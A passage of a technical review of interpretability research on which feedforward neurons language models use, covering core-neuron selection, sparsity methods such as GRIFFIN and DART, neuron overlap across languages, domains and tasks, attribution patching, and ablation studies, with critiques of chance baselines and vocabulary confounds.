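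The decline in similarity with distance is more informative than its level, because hot neurons that were equally active throughout a text would produce the same similarity at every distance. The drop of about 20 points means that tokens share additional neurons with nearby tokens, which fits the earlier finding that many hot neurons change their activity as the text proceeds.

### Whether a text's core neurons follow its meaning

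In *CoreInfer*, Wang, Vahidian and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that each text has a set of core neurons that depends on the text's meaning and settles as the text gets longer. To find this set, they take the neurons with positive activations on each token and keep the strongest 40%. They then count how often each neuron appears in these token-level sets and keep the most frequent ones, usually 20% or 40% of the layer. GRIFFIN instead adds up how strongly each neuron activates.

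In a layer of OPT-6.7B, the core set was still changing when the text had fewer than 100 tokens and was almost constant between 200 and 300 tokens. Adding 8 tokens to a 256-token text changed the core set by 3%, and adding 64 changed it by 6%.

This stability is weaker evidence than it looks, because the core set comes from a running count. The added tokens make up only 3% and 20% of the longer texts, so the original 256 tokens largely determine the new set. A running count would also settle even if each token's neurons were independent of other tokens' neurons, because it approaches each neuron's average frequency. Comparing the core neurons of the first 256 tokens with those of the next 256 alone would be more informative.

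The evidence linking core neurons to meaning is better. Wang and colleagues ran the model on news items about business, sport, science and world affairs, and the sets of core neurons clustered by topic in every layer after the third, more clearly in deeper layers. They also used two collections of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity in meaning. Across five OPT and Llama models, these ratings correlated with core-neuron similarity at 0.52 to 0.66 on one collection and 0.41 to 0.51 on the other.

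But texts with similar meanings also tend to use the same words. Two reports about football will both contain "goal" and "match", and neurons that respond to those words would make the core sets similar even if nothing in the layer represented the topic. Comparing paraphrases that have few words in common, or texts that share many words but differ in meaning, would separate the two explanations.

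Wang and colleagues found that a short prompt is often not enough to identify the neurons needed for the answer. The table gives OPT-6.7B's exact-match accuracy on trivia questions and its BLEU score, which measures similarity to a reference translation, on translation tasks.

| Task | All neurons | Chosen from the prompt | Chosen from similar texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, six examples in the prompt | 34.9 | 32.8 | – |
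| Trivia, no examples | 21.2 | 12.0 | 21.8 |
| German to English, six examples | 30.4 | 27.9 | – |
| German to English, no examples | 28.7 | 12.2 | 26.3 |
| Romanian to English, six examples | 30.7 | 29.3 | – |
| Romanian to English, no examples | 29.0 | 3.4 | 27.8 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to short prompts, whose core neurons haven't settled. In translation, the language of the prompt may also contribute. A prompt with examples includes English translations, but one without examples is mostly in German or Romanian, so it may not activate the neurons the model needs to write English.

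For short prompts, CoreInfer therefore uses the neurons that are most often core neurons in a group of similar texts. This restored most or all of the lost performance, so the neurons that similar texts share can be a better guide to what a text will need than its own prompt.

### When the selected neurons go out of date

A selection of neurons made from the prompt can also fail because the answer is long. When Dong, Chen and Chi varied the lengths on WikiText, GRIFFIN came closer to the full model with longer prompts and shorter continuations. Reasoning models are a hard case because they write chains of intermediate steps that are often far longer than the question.

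In *Scalable LLM Reasoning Acceleration with Low-rank Distillation*, Dong, Acun and colleagues (2025) compared GRIFFIN with CATS on three such models at 50% sparsity. Three of the four authors had also worked on GRIFFIN. CATS selects neurons separately for each token, by their gate values. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and on the harder AIME 2024.

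| Model | Test | All neurons | GRIFFIN | CATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | MATH-500 | 79.4 | 42.0 | 72.0 |
| | AIME 2024 | 30.0 | 2.5 | 11.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | MATH-500 | 90.2 | 80.6 | 89.2 |
| | AIME 2024 | 47.5 | 21.7 | 34.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | MATH-500 | 92.8 | 89.8 | 92.8 |
| | AIME 2024 | 63.3 | 32.5 | 58.3 |

Dong, Acun and colleagues applied GRIFFIN only to the first half of the network, but the smallest model still lost almost half its accuracy on MATH-500. The largest model lost little accuracy on MATH-500 but about half on AIME, so a good result on an easier test doesn't show that the removed neurons are unnecessary.

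Accuracy on long answers would suffer even if the neurons chosen from the prompt remained the best possible half, because each additional token could introduce an error that misdirects the reasoning. This probably explains some of the lost accuracy, since CATS also reduced accuracy on AIME. But CATS, which can change its neurons at every token, did better than GRIFFIN in every row. Dong, Acun and colleagues also obtained further improvements by reselecting neurons during generation. Both results suggest that the neurons a model needs change during generation.

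Tyagi, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *DART-ing Through the Drift*, examined what happens when the generated text changes topic. They averaged the output of the last attention layer over ten tokens at a time and compared each average with the average over the tokens used to select the neurons. In one example, the full model moved to a new subject and remained coherent, and the cosine similarity between the two averages fell sharply from token 425 to token 475. With a fixed selection of neurons, the similarity stayed above 0.6 and the text became incoherent. They call this failure knowledge drift and attribute it to attention steering the model towards the new subject while the feedforward layers lack the neurons for it.

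Their method, DART, monitors this similarity and selects new neurons when it stays unusually low over several stretches of text. On summarising tasks, DART scored up to three times as high as a fixed selection of neurons, and close to the full model. It also keeps more neurons in the layers that change the residual stream most, so some of its advantage may come from how it divides neurons between layers.

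## Overlap between domains, tasks and languages

Researchers compare kinds of text, such as German and Hindi or law and biology, by pooling activations over many examples of each kind, selecting the neurons with the highest totals, and measuring how much the selected sets overlap. Pooling filters out neurons that respond to one unusual passage but keeps any that respond to something common in that kind of text, including its ordinary vocabulary.

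Related subjects can activate overlapping sets of neurons just because they share vocabulary. Suppose each neuron in a layer responds to a single word, and researchers select the 500 most active neurons for each subject. If physics and chemistry share 350 of their 500 most common words, and physics and law share 200, the Jaccard indices of their neuron sets are 0.54 and 0.25. The more closely related subjects overlap more, although no neuron represents a subject. An engineer could still use these sets to decide which neurons to load, but they wouldn't be evidence that the model has a module for physics.

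### Neuron sets for 30 languages

Tan and colleagues trained a translation model on 61 million sentence pairs between English and 30 languages from five families. The model has six encoder layers and six decoder layers, with 4,096 ReLU neurons in each feedforward layer. For each translation direction, they selected neurons with their 95% rule, which is based on how many validation sentences activate each neuron. They then calculated the Jaccard index between the selected sets for every pair of directions in every layer, comparing source languages in the encoder and target languages in the decoder.

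A made-up layer of four neurons, run on 100 sentences in each of two languages, shows how the rule works.

| Neuron | Sentences in which it is active, language A | Sentences in which it is active, language B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 | 5 |
| 3 | 15 | 80 |
| 4 | 5 | 15 |

Both columns add up to 200, so each set has to reach 95% of that, or 190. The set for language A contains neurons 1, 2 and 3, and the set for language B contains 1, 3 and 4. They share two of the four neurons, so the index is 0.5. The counts for neuron 2 differ between the languages by 75 sentences and those for neuron 4 by only 10, but the index counts both as neurons that only one language uses.

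In the first decoder layer, languages from the same family generally shared more neurons than languages from different families. Topic can't explain this, because the validation sentences are translations of the same news texts. Shared vocabulary may explain some of it. Maltese overlapped strongly with the Romance languages, which Tan and colleagues attribute to borrowed words. But Arabic and Hebrew also overlapped strongly, even though they use different scripts and so can share few tokens. The amount of training data is also unlikely to explain their overlap, since eight other languages also had 5 million sentence pairs.

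The model also receives a language tag at the start of each sentence. A neuron that responds only to the Hebrew tag is active in every Hebrew sentence, so it gets the highest possible count. Repeating the count without the tags would show how much of the difference between languages the tags cause.

The 95% rule keeps about 75% of the neurons, and two random sets of that size have a Jaccard index of 0.60. The heat maps use a colour scale from 0.40 to 0.80, so a colour in the middle of the scale represents the overlap expected by chance.

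Set size matters even more for the paper's main finding about depth. Overlap between languages rose from layer to layer in the encoder and fell in the decoder. Tan and colleagues take this to mean that the encoder gradually converts different languages into a common form and the decoder separates them again. But the sets also grew through the encoder and shrank through the decoder, so the overlap expected by chance rose and fell in the same way. If the share of neurons in each set rose from 65% to 85%, for instance, the index for random sets would rise from 0.48 to 0.74. Testing the interpretation would require subtracting the chance value in each layer. Comparisons within a layer, such as Arabic with Hebrew against Arabic with German, are less affected by this problem.

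### Leaving out the neurons that all languages use

Large sets like these contain many hot neurons, which raise the overlap between every pair of languages. To avoid this and isolate language-specific neurons, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, selected neurons in the same way, with a threshold of 90%, and then removed every neuron that appeared in all the languages' sets.

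Excluding the neurons common to all languages can change the index considerably. Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons and each language's set has 5,000, of which 3,000 are common to all languages and the other 2,000 are random. Two languages then have an index of 0.56 with the common neurons and 0.17 without them. The lower value better indicates whether the two languages have a special relationship. Here it equals the chance value for sets of 2,000 drawn from the remaining 7,000, as it should for random sets.

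But the result depends on which languages the study includes. With only two languages, removing the neurons that both use would always reduce the index to zero. Adding a language usually shrinks the set of neurons that all the languages use, so more neurons stay in the comparison. Indices from studies with different numbers of languages therefore aren't comparable.

Trinley and colleagues compared Aya-23-8B, a model trained on a balanced mix of 23 languages, with the mainly English Llama 3.1 8B and a version of LLaMA-2 adapted to Chinese. They replaced 25%, 50% or 75% of the words in French and Chinese sentences with English, Spanish, Italian, Japanese or Korean words. French-based mixtures overlapped more with one another than Chinese-based mixtures did. The difference was statistically significant in 24 to 31 of the 32 layers, depending on the model, but averaged only 0.004 to 0.006. The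 researchers describe the patterns of sharing as relatively weak.

Vocabulary could plausibly explain even this small difference. Three of the five languages mixed into French use its alphabet and have many similar words, whereas only Japanese shares many characters with Chinese. The largest difference, 0.101, was in Aya's first layer, where a token's vector still depends mostly on the token itself. The Chinese-adapted model also showed more overlap for French, which would be odd if the amount of training in a language determined the result.

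The ranking reversed when Trinley and colleagues used a different selection rule. For each mixture, they ranked Aya's neurons by how well their average activation distinguished mixed text from unmixed text, and kept the top 1,000. Pairs of Chinese-based mixtures now shared 332 neurons on average and pairs of French-based mixtures shared 138, while a French-based and a Chinese-based mixture shared 83. Random sets of this size would share only a handful. The reversal would make sense if some of these neurons respond to a change of script, since English, Spanish and Italian words introduce Latin letters into a Chinese sentence but don't change the script of a French one. Trinley and colleagues acknowledge that these are better described as code-mixing neurons than as language neurons.

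### The same pattern in an untrained model

Another way to exclude hot neurons is to rank neurons by relative activity. *Modularity in Transformers* divides a neuron's average absolute activation on one class of text by its average on The Pile, a large and varied collection. A neuron that averages 2 on both gets a score of 1, while one that averages 0.5 on biology and 0.1 on The Pile gets a score of 5. (The printed formula has the fraction upside down, which must be a misprint, since removing the selected neurons harms the class in question.)

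The study selected the top 1% of neurons in Mistral 7B for each of several classes of text, such as computer code, court opinions, emails and medical abstracts, and calculated the share of each set's neurons that also appeared in each of the other sets. This share would be 1% by chance. Overlap was higher among classes that one would expect to be similar, including two collections of medical papers and a set of health research grants, and between two collections of technical discussion.

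These overlaps correlated with those in a randomly initialised copy of the model. Training generally lowered the overlaps, including most of the extreme ones, particularly between dissimilar classes. Similar classes kept or increased their overlap.

Similar word frequencies are enough to produce this pattern in a random network. Some neurons happen to respond strongly to "patient", "dose" and "clinical". Medical abstracts and medical papers both contain these words more often than The Pile does, so those neurons score highly for both classes.

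The overlap between related classes therefore isn't evidence of learned specialisation by itself. The change during training is better evidence. Similar classes kept their overlap while dissimilar ones lost it, which suggests that the trained model separates kinds of text more than their differences in vocabulary would explain. However, the control used a single random model, so it doesn't show how much the pattern would vary with other random weights. Comparing the trained model with an untrained one also can't rule out subtler effects of vocabulary, because the trained model may have learned to treat related words such as "dose" and "dosage" alike.

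The paper interprets the correlation as support for a weak version of the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a network contains useful subnetworks before training. This interpretation goes too far because Mistral did not start training from these random weights, so neuron 500 in the random copy is unrelated to neuron 500 in Mistral. The same classes overlap in both models, but similar word frequencies would be enough to cause that.

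### Mathematics, code and general text

*RACE* compares broader kinds of text and ranks neurons by their effect on the layer's output. For each token, it measures how far the vector added by a neuron extends in the direction of the layer's total output. A neuron ranks highly if this contribution is positive, large and steady over many tokens. A neuron that usually opposes the rest of the layer's output can't be selected, however active it is.

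The paper selects the top neurons in each layer, one set each for mathematics problems, Python programming and Wikipedia text, and averages the three-way Jaccard index over the layers. It does this separately for the feedforward layers and for attention. The chance values in the table are for random sets. If each set contains a share s of the units, the index is s³/(1 − (1 − s)³).

| Share selected | Feedforward neurons | Attention units | By chance |
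|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.085 | 0.264 | 0.00003 |
| 5% | 0.110 | 0.249 | 0.0009 |
| 10% | 0.137 | 0.258 | 0.004 |

The paper emphasises that feedforward neurons overlap less than attention units, but their overlap of 0.085 is still about 2,500 times the chance value. Most of the top neurons differ between domains, but a small group ranks highly in every domain.

The feedforward units are neurons in the usual sense, while an attention unit is one entry of the attention heads' combined output, multiplied by its own output vector. Each head contains many of these units, and they all depend on the same choice of which tokens to attend to. A few heads that are important in every domain could therefore supply many of the common attention units. The comparison shows that the two kinds of layer differ under this ranking, but not that individual attention units are general in the same sense as a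 hot feedforward neuron.

The paper also collected activations differently across domains, using tokens generated by the model for mathematics and code but existing text for Wikipedia. Some neurons might differ between the sets because of this rather than the subject. The vocabularies are also very different, since programs are full of brackets and indentation. One could reduce both problems by having the model read existing text in all three domains and selecting neurons only on tokens that are common in all of them, such as "the" or "is". If the sets still differed, the neurons would have to be responding to context.

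### Overlap at different depths

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs*, came close to such a test by recording feedforward activations only at the last token of each prompt, just before the model answers. They gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct exam questions in 14 subjects. For each subject, they selected the 500 neurons (about 4.5%) in a layer with the highest average activation.

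They compared the sets in four of the 36 layers:

- In layer 5, almost all pairs of subjects had high overlap.
- In layers 15 and 25, related subjects formed blocks with high overlap, and unrelated subjects overlapped much less. The blocks were clearest in layer 25.
- In layer 35, overlap rose again and the blocks became less distinct.

Pan and colleagues don't define their overlap measure, which could be containment or a Jaccard index. The choice affects the overlap values but not their ranking, because all the sets are the same size. The equal sizes also make chance overlap identical in every layer, so this comparison of depths is cleaner than the one between languages.

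Pan and colleagues conclude that early layers contain representations common to all subjects. A simpler explanation is that the neurons are similar across subjects because they were measured on the same tokens. Prompts in a standard format normally end with the same tokens whatever the question, and little information from the rest of the prompt can have reached those tokens by an early layer. If the neurons were measured on the words of the questions, early layers might differ between subjects more than any others, as they did between mixtures of French and Chinese. The rise in layer 35 may have a similar cause, since the model is about to write an option letter in every subject.

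The middle layers provide better evidence for a difference between subjects. If the last token is always the same, any difference in which neurons are active at that position must come from information about the subject that attention carried from earlier tokens. That information could still be a summary of the question's vocabulary, and finding out whether it is more abstract would require a test with reworded questions.

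The total amount of activation was similar for all subjects within most layers, so the differences lay mainly in which neurons were active.

### The same question in different words

If neurons followed the meaning of a prompt, two prompts that ask for the same fact should activate similar sets even when they look nothing alike. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, tested this with prompts that a computer had optimised to get correct answers. They used two small OPT models and facts such as which continent a place is on. Each fact had three types of prompt:

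- sentences written by people, such as one stating that a place "belongs to the continent of" the missing word
- strings of five tokens chosen by an algorithm, which are mostly gibberish
- sequences of five vectors that don't correspond to any tokens

The optimised prompts worked better than the ones people wrote. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, people's prompts produced the right answer 29% of the time, compared with 46% for the gibberish prompts and 58% for the vectors. The table gives the overlap of active feedforward neurons on a scale from 0 to 100, along with two correlations across pairs of prompts. Each range in the table covers both models.

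| Measure | Prompts of the same type | Prompts of different types |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of active neurons | 33 to 66 | 13 to 26 |
| Correlation between similarity of the prompts and overlap | 0.65 to 0.89 | 0.03 to 0.24 |
| Correlation between overlap and agreement in the answers | 0.53 to 0.66 | −0.04 to 0.13 |

The form of a prompt thus affected which neurons were active far more than its purpose did. Within a type, similar prompts activated similar neurons and tended to produce the same answers. Between types, overlap was almost useless for predicting whether the answers would agree. A model can therefore reach the same answer with largely different neurons, and two inputs can have a low Jaccard index even though they serve the same purpose.

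Kervadec and colleagues suggest that the models have a separate pathway for unnatural language, but the result can be explained without one. Any two inputs with very different tokens would activate different neurons in layers that respond to tokens, and a sequence of vectors outside the vocabulary differs from ordinary text about as much as an input can. Overlap between input types was somewhat higher in the larger of the two models, but both are very small by current standards, so it is unclear whether the gap would persist in a much larger model.

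The prompts are also an extreme case. Ordinary paraphrases share more words and are closer to the models' training data, so they probably activate more of the same neurons. The experiment shows that differences in form can cause low overlap between two domains, but not that they explain the differences between school subjects or between programming and prose.

### Removing or amplifying the selected neurons

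Most of these studies also changed the model to test whether the selected neurons matter for their domain.

Tan and colleagues continued training their translation model with each direction restricted to its own selected neurons. Translation scores rose by 1.3 points on average, but fell by 0.2 when each direction used a random 70% of the neurons instead. The selection clearly contains useful information, but a random set also leaves out many neurons that every language needs. A better test of specialisation would give each direction the neurons selected for an unrelated language, which would keep those shared neurons and remove only the language-specific ones.

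*Modularity in Transformers* removed the neurons selected for one class of text until the model's accuracy at predicting the next token in that class fell by about 20%. Removing the neurons for GitHub code lowered accuracy on a separate collection of code by 19% and on physics texts by only 2%. Part of this difference must come from vocabulary, since predicting code means predicting the tokens of code. Removing the neurons for medical abstracts left the model with only 62% of its original score on professional medicine questions but all of its score on professional law, which is harder to explain by vocabulary.

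Neurons selected for one class were sometimes important for another. Removing the neurons selected for philosophy papers reduced accuracy on European Parliament proceedings to 44% of the original, a much larger drop than removing the neurons selected for the proceedings themselves caused. The proceedings are in many languages, so some of the "philosophy" neurons may be important for languages other than English.

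RACE's neurons had the most selective effects. The paper took the top neurons for Python programming in Qwen3-4B, excluded those that also ranked highly for Wikipedia text, and set the remaining top 1% in each feedforward layer to zero.

| Test | All neurons | Without the code neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Python tasks used for the selection | 82.3% | 3.2% |
| Other Python tasks | 83.5% | 1.2% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 85.4% |
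| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 81.4% | 82.4% |

About 97 neurons per layer were thus essential for writing Python and unnecessary for answering general questions. These neurons may represent programming concepts or produce Python's syntax. Programs would fail without them in either case, so the failures don't show which explanation is right. Another experiment in the paper selected a more specialized set of ten neurons per layer, using only statements that contain a comprehension, Python's compact notation for building a list from a loop. Without these neurons, the number of solutions with a comprehension fell from 55 to 16 on the same Python tasks. In one failed solution, the model wrote the brackets and the formula for squaring a number but left out the loop.

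Pan and colleagues amplified neurons instead of removing them. They multiplied the activations of each subject's top 100 neurons by 1.5 and those of the next 400 by 1.2, in the 21 layers where this had helped on validation questions. Overall accuracy rose from 31.6% to 32.9%, with chemistry gaining 5.3 points and philosophy losing 5.0. Amplifying the neurons in all 36 layers reduced overall accuracy to 29.4%. Since many of the top 500 neurons are the same for every subject, the gain might not depend on the subject-specific ones. Pan and colleagues did not report a test of this, such as amplifying the chemistry neurons during law questions.

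## Overlap among the neurons that a task depends on

A neuron can respond to something in a prompt without affecting the answer. To continue "The keys on the table", a model has to score "are" above "is", and many neurons will be more active after "keys" than after "key". Some of these neurons affect which verb scores higher, while others produce output that later layers don't use or that raises both scores equally. The most active neurons on a task can include all of these, so the sets for two tasks may overlap mainly in neurons that neither task needs. Researchers can avoid this by selecting neurons according to their estimated effect on the answer.

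### Attribution patching

The direct way to measure a neuron's effect is activation patching. One runs the model on a prompt, replaces the neuron's activation with its value from a different prompt, and records how much the output changes. This takes a separate run for every neuron, and Llama 3.1 70B has about 2.3 million of them. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from two forward passes and one backward pass, as Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, explain. Han and colleagues apply it to feedforward neurons as follows:

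1. Write a minimal pair, meaning two prompts of equal length that differ in one detail and have different correct answers, such as "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table".
2. Run the model on both prompts and record each neuron's activation at the last token before the answer. Subtract the alternative prompt's value from the original's.
3. Take the score the model gives to "are" minus the score it gives to "is". Compute the gradient of this output difference for each neuron, which is how fast the difference would grow if the neuron's activation increased.
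4. Multiply the activation difference by the gradient.
5. Add up the products over all the pairs in a task and rank the neurons by the total.

Three made-up neurons show what the product selects.

| Neuron | Activation, "keys" | Activation, "key" | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to plurals and influences the verb | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Responds to plurals only | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
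| Influences the verb, equally active on both prompts | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The model may need the third neuron to produce a verb at all, but the neuron's score is zero because it doesn't help to tell the two prompts apart. Attribution patching therefore finds the neurons that carry the difference between the prompts, which may be only some of the neurons the task requires. It also tends to exclude hot neurons whose activation is the same for both prompts. These neurons inflate the overlap between sets selected by activity.

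### How accurate the estimates are

The product equals the true effect only if the output changes in a straight line as the activation changes. If M(z) is the output difference when the neuron's activation is z, changing the activation by δ has the effect

M(z + δ) − M(z) = M′(z)δ + ½M″(z)δ² + smaller terms

Attribution patching keeps only the first term. Zhang and Wang (2026) found in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that the second term causes most of the error. They also found that the curvature M″ comes mainly from the layers after the neuron rather than from the neuron's own activation function. Computing the second term takes one more backward pass. In Llama 3.1 8B, a version that splits the change into five steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

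Gradient-based scores can miss an important neuron when the gradient is close to zero. *AtP* (2024) describes this problem in attention heads that already put nearly all their weight on one token. Small changes barely affect such a head, but a large one may affect it strongly. A feedforward neuron that influences such a head in a later layer could therefore get a score near zero even if patching it would change the answer.

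Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with true patching effects on a task about Python documentation in a small model, scoring connections between components rather than neurons. The estimates were only weakly related to the true effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large. Still, they found that ranking connections by the estimates recovered known circuits (the parts of a model that carry out a task) better overall than an established method based on activation patching. This suggests that the estimates can be useful for finding candidates even when their values are inaccurate, but researchers then need to check the selected neurons by intervening on them.

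### Testing the neurons by ablation

Han and colleagues ran attribution patching on six instruction-tuned models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen2.5, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 families. Their 46 tasks include judging whether an object floats or sinks and how someone feels after winning a competition. They used only prompt pairs for which the model answered both versions correctly. For each task they selected the top 0.1% of neurons, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

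To check the selection, they took the top neurons for one task and ablated them during another. The model processed the second task's original prompt, but the selected neurons' activations were replaced with those from its alternative prompt. For example, the model might process "Some customers know these" while the neurons selected for subject-verb agreement have their activations from "Some customers know this". If the model then assigns a higher probability to "man" than to "men", those neurons carry number information in both tasks.

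The table gives the average Jaccard index, as a percentage, and the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning (20 tasks) | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language (8) | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning (9) | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
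| Social reasoning (9) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 | 2.5 |

Ablating neurons from the same domain did about ten times as much damage as ablating the same number from another domain. Same-domain ablation did more damage in all four domains, although the difference in accuracy loss for social reasoning was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). The overlap and ablation results therefore both indicate that tasks within a domain depend on some of the same neurons.

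However, on average, more than three-quarters of a task's top neurons are missing from the top set of another task in the same domain. For sets of equal size, a Jaccard index of 12.9% means that two tasks share about 23% of their top neurons, and an index of 3.0% means that they share about 6%.

The accuracy losses also need careful interpretation because activations from the alternative prompt push the model towards the wrong answer. Han and colleagues repeated the test in Qwen2.5-32B with two other kinds of ablation that only remove the neurons' information about the prompt. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy were lost within each domain.

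| Domain | Alternative prompt's values | Average values | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

With average values or zeros, the losses within each domain were still larger than those in other domains, which were at most 0.7 points. But the model could evidently do most of these tasks without the neurons. Misleading information in 0.1% of the neurons can change an answer that the model would still get right if that information were absent. The 25.9-point figure is therefore good evidence that the neurons carry relevant information, but much weaker evidence that the domain's tasks require them.

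### Whether wording explains the overlap

Tasks in the same domain often use similar words. To test whether this explains the overlap, Han and colleagues also grouped the tasks by four measures of prompt similarity. They scored each grouping with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match with the four domains and about 0 for a random grouping. Grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78. Grouping by prompt similarity scored 0.39 with SBERT (a model that represents the meaning of sentences), 0.36 with average word vectors, 0.12 with counts of shared words, and 0.04 with Qwen's own token vectors.

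Han and colleagues also used regression to test whether tasks in the same domain share more neurons than the similarity of their prompts predicts. The tasks do, but the extra overlap depends heavily on the measure of similarity. It was 0.38 to 0.47 standard deviations with three of the measures and only 0.14 with SBERT. Without adjusting for similarity, the difference between domains was at least 0.68 standard deviations in each of the six models. The calculations differ slightly, but the results suggest that similarity of meaning could account for most of the difference. However, sentences about emotions resemble one another partly because they require the same kind of reasoning, so the SBERT adjustment may remove some of the effect that Han and colleagues want to measure.

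The controls compare only the prompts, not the answers. Most of the formal tasks have numerical answers, so neurons that raise the scores of particular numbers could rank highly in many of them, from sums to Python loops. Sums with answers in digits drew on the same neurons as sums with answers in words, which is evidence against this being the full explanation. Giving the logic tasks numerical answers, or the arithmetic tasks yes/no answers, would be a better test.

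The researchers repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). It answered both versions correctly for 77% of the language pairs but only 3% to 9% of the pairs in the other three domains, usually because it gave the same answer to both versions. Tasks in the same domain still overlapped 2.7 times as much as tasks in different domains. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6 and was borderline statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the structure depends on the model being able to solve the tasks and doesn't come from the datasets or the method.

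GPT-2 shows that these prompts don't produce the full pattern in every model, but it is a weak control for anything more specific. It has only 36,864 feedforward neurons, so the top 0.1% is about 37 neurons, and overlaps between such small sets are noisy. If GPT-2 hardly distinguishes the two prompts in a pair, attribution patching also has little output difference to trace, and the ranking may be mostly noise. Larger models differ from GPT-2 in much more than their ability to solve these tasks. A closer comparison would use checkpoints of one large model, saved before and after it learned the tasks.

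### The neurons that different domains share

The 3.0% overlap between domains is small but far above chance, and it grows with the size of the sets of neurons. Han and colleagues repeated the comparison at four cut-offs. The last column adds the index for random sets.

| Neurons selected | Within domains | Between domains | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
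| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

The difference between domains shrinks from about 10 percentage points to 4 as the sets grow. Han and colleagues attribute this partly to less specialised neurons entering the sets and partly to large sets overlapping more by chance. Chance explains only a quarter of the 10.2%, so many of the added neurons must be common to several domains. The domains therefore look more separate in the top thousand or so neurons than in the top hundred thousand.

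A layer-matched baseline would be higher than these chance values, but it could hardly reach 3.0%. For random sets to have an index that high, each would have to contain about 5.8% of the neurons it was drawn from. Each set is only 0.1% of the model, so all its neurons would have to come from one or two layers of an 80-layer model, and the real sets are spread much more widely.

Layers matter more in comparisons between domains. Language had the lowest overlap with other domains, at 1.0%, and was the only domain with top neurons in the early layers. If half of a language task's top neurons were in layers where reasoning tasks had none, at most half could be shared. Matching the sets of neurons by layer would correct for this.

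Han and colleagues interpret the early language neurons as a first stage that parses the sentence before the reasoning begins, but the layout of the tasks could explain them more simply. Several language tasks change the last word before the answer, such as "these" to "this", so activations at that position can differ from the first layer onwards. The last token of "132 − 129 =" is the same in both versions, so early neurons can't differ there until attention has brought in information about the numbers. Attribution at the last token would then find early neurons for language and none for arithmetic, even if early layers processed both.

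Prompt format may also account for some of the 3.0% overlap. Seven of the nine physical tasks and three of the nine social tasks begin with two solved examples, and a neuron that helps the model copy their format could matter in both domains. Physical reasoning had the highest overlap with other domains.

Overlap of this size also appears outside Han and colleagues' tasks. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) selected the most influential 0.5% of neurons for each of seven tasks and found that at least 5% of them were shared across tasks in two Gemma models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the neurons for PIQA, the test of everyday physical reasoning, had almost no overlap with those for other tasks. GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model, so the router may have sent PIQA's tokens to different experts from the other tasks' tokens. In that case, PIQA would share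 few neurons with the other tasks regardless of the neurons' function.

### The comparison with the human brain

Han and colleagues chose their four domains because neuroscientists have linked each one to a different network in the human brain. They conclude that language models develop the same modular organisation. Brains have to save energy, and using separate groups of neurons for separate tasks is one way to keep most neurons inactive. Training doesn't penalise these models for active neurons, so the researchers argue that specialisation doesn't require energy limits. They suggest instead that separate neurons keep different computations from interfering with one another, and that modularity may be a general principle of intelligent systems.

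The study compares how tasks group together, and it contains no brain recordings. Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of the 46 tasks have never been tested in brains. They assigned those tasks to networks based on what is known about similar tasks. The likeness also doesn't extend to physical layout, since brain networks occupy different regions while the models' top neurons for the three kinds of reasoning lie in the same layers.

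Brains and language models are also probably not independent examples. The models learn from text that people wrote, and people write about arithmetic, physical objects and feelings in different words and often in different documents, so a model could learn to separate these subjects from its training data. Even without a penalty, something in training can favour sparse activity, since T5's activations became about 97% sparse that way. The results show that a grouping taken from neuroscience fits these models fairly well, but not that brains and models developed it for the same reason.

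### Whether the same neurons matter from one example to the next

Han and colleagues add up scores over a whole task, so their method can't show whether each example uses the same neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, by Michael Li and Nishant Subramani, tests this in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks are addition, true-or-false logic, choosing the right name to complete a sentence, questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, Li and Subramani selected the 10% of neurons with the highest attribution scores.

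They then built a set for the task from the neurons that appeared in at least a share P of the examples' sets. If Cᵢ is the set for example i and S is the task's set, then

Reuse@P = the average over all examples of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

Suppose four examples have the sets {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4} and {5,6}. At P = 50%, a neuron has to appear in at least two of these sets, so the task's set contains only neuron 1. Neuron 1 makes up half of each of the first three sets and none of the last, so Reuse@50% is 37.5%.

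In the real models, the median Reuse@50% was 3.9% for neurons. It was 88.6% when Li and Subramani selected whole components (attention heads and complete feedforward layers) in the same way. At P = 85%, neuron reuse was effectively zero.

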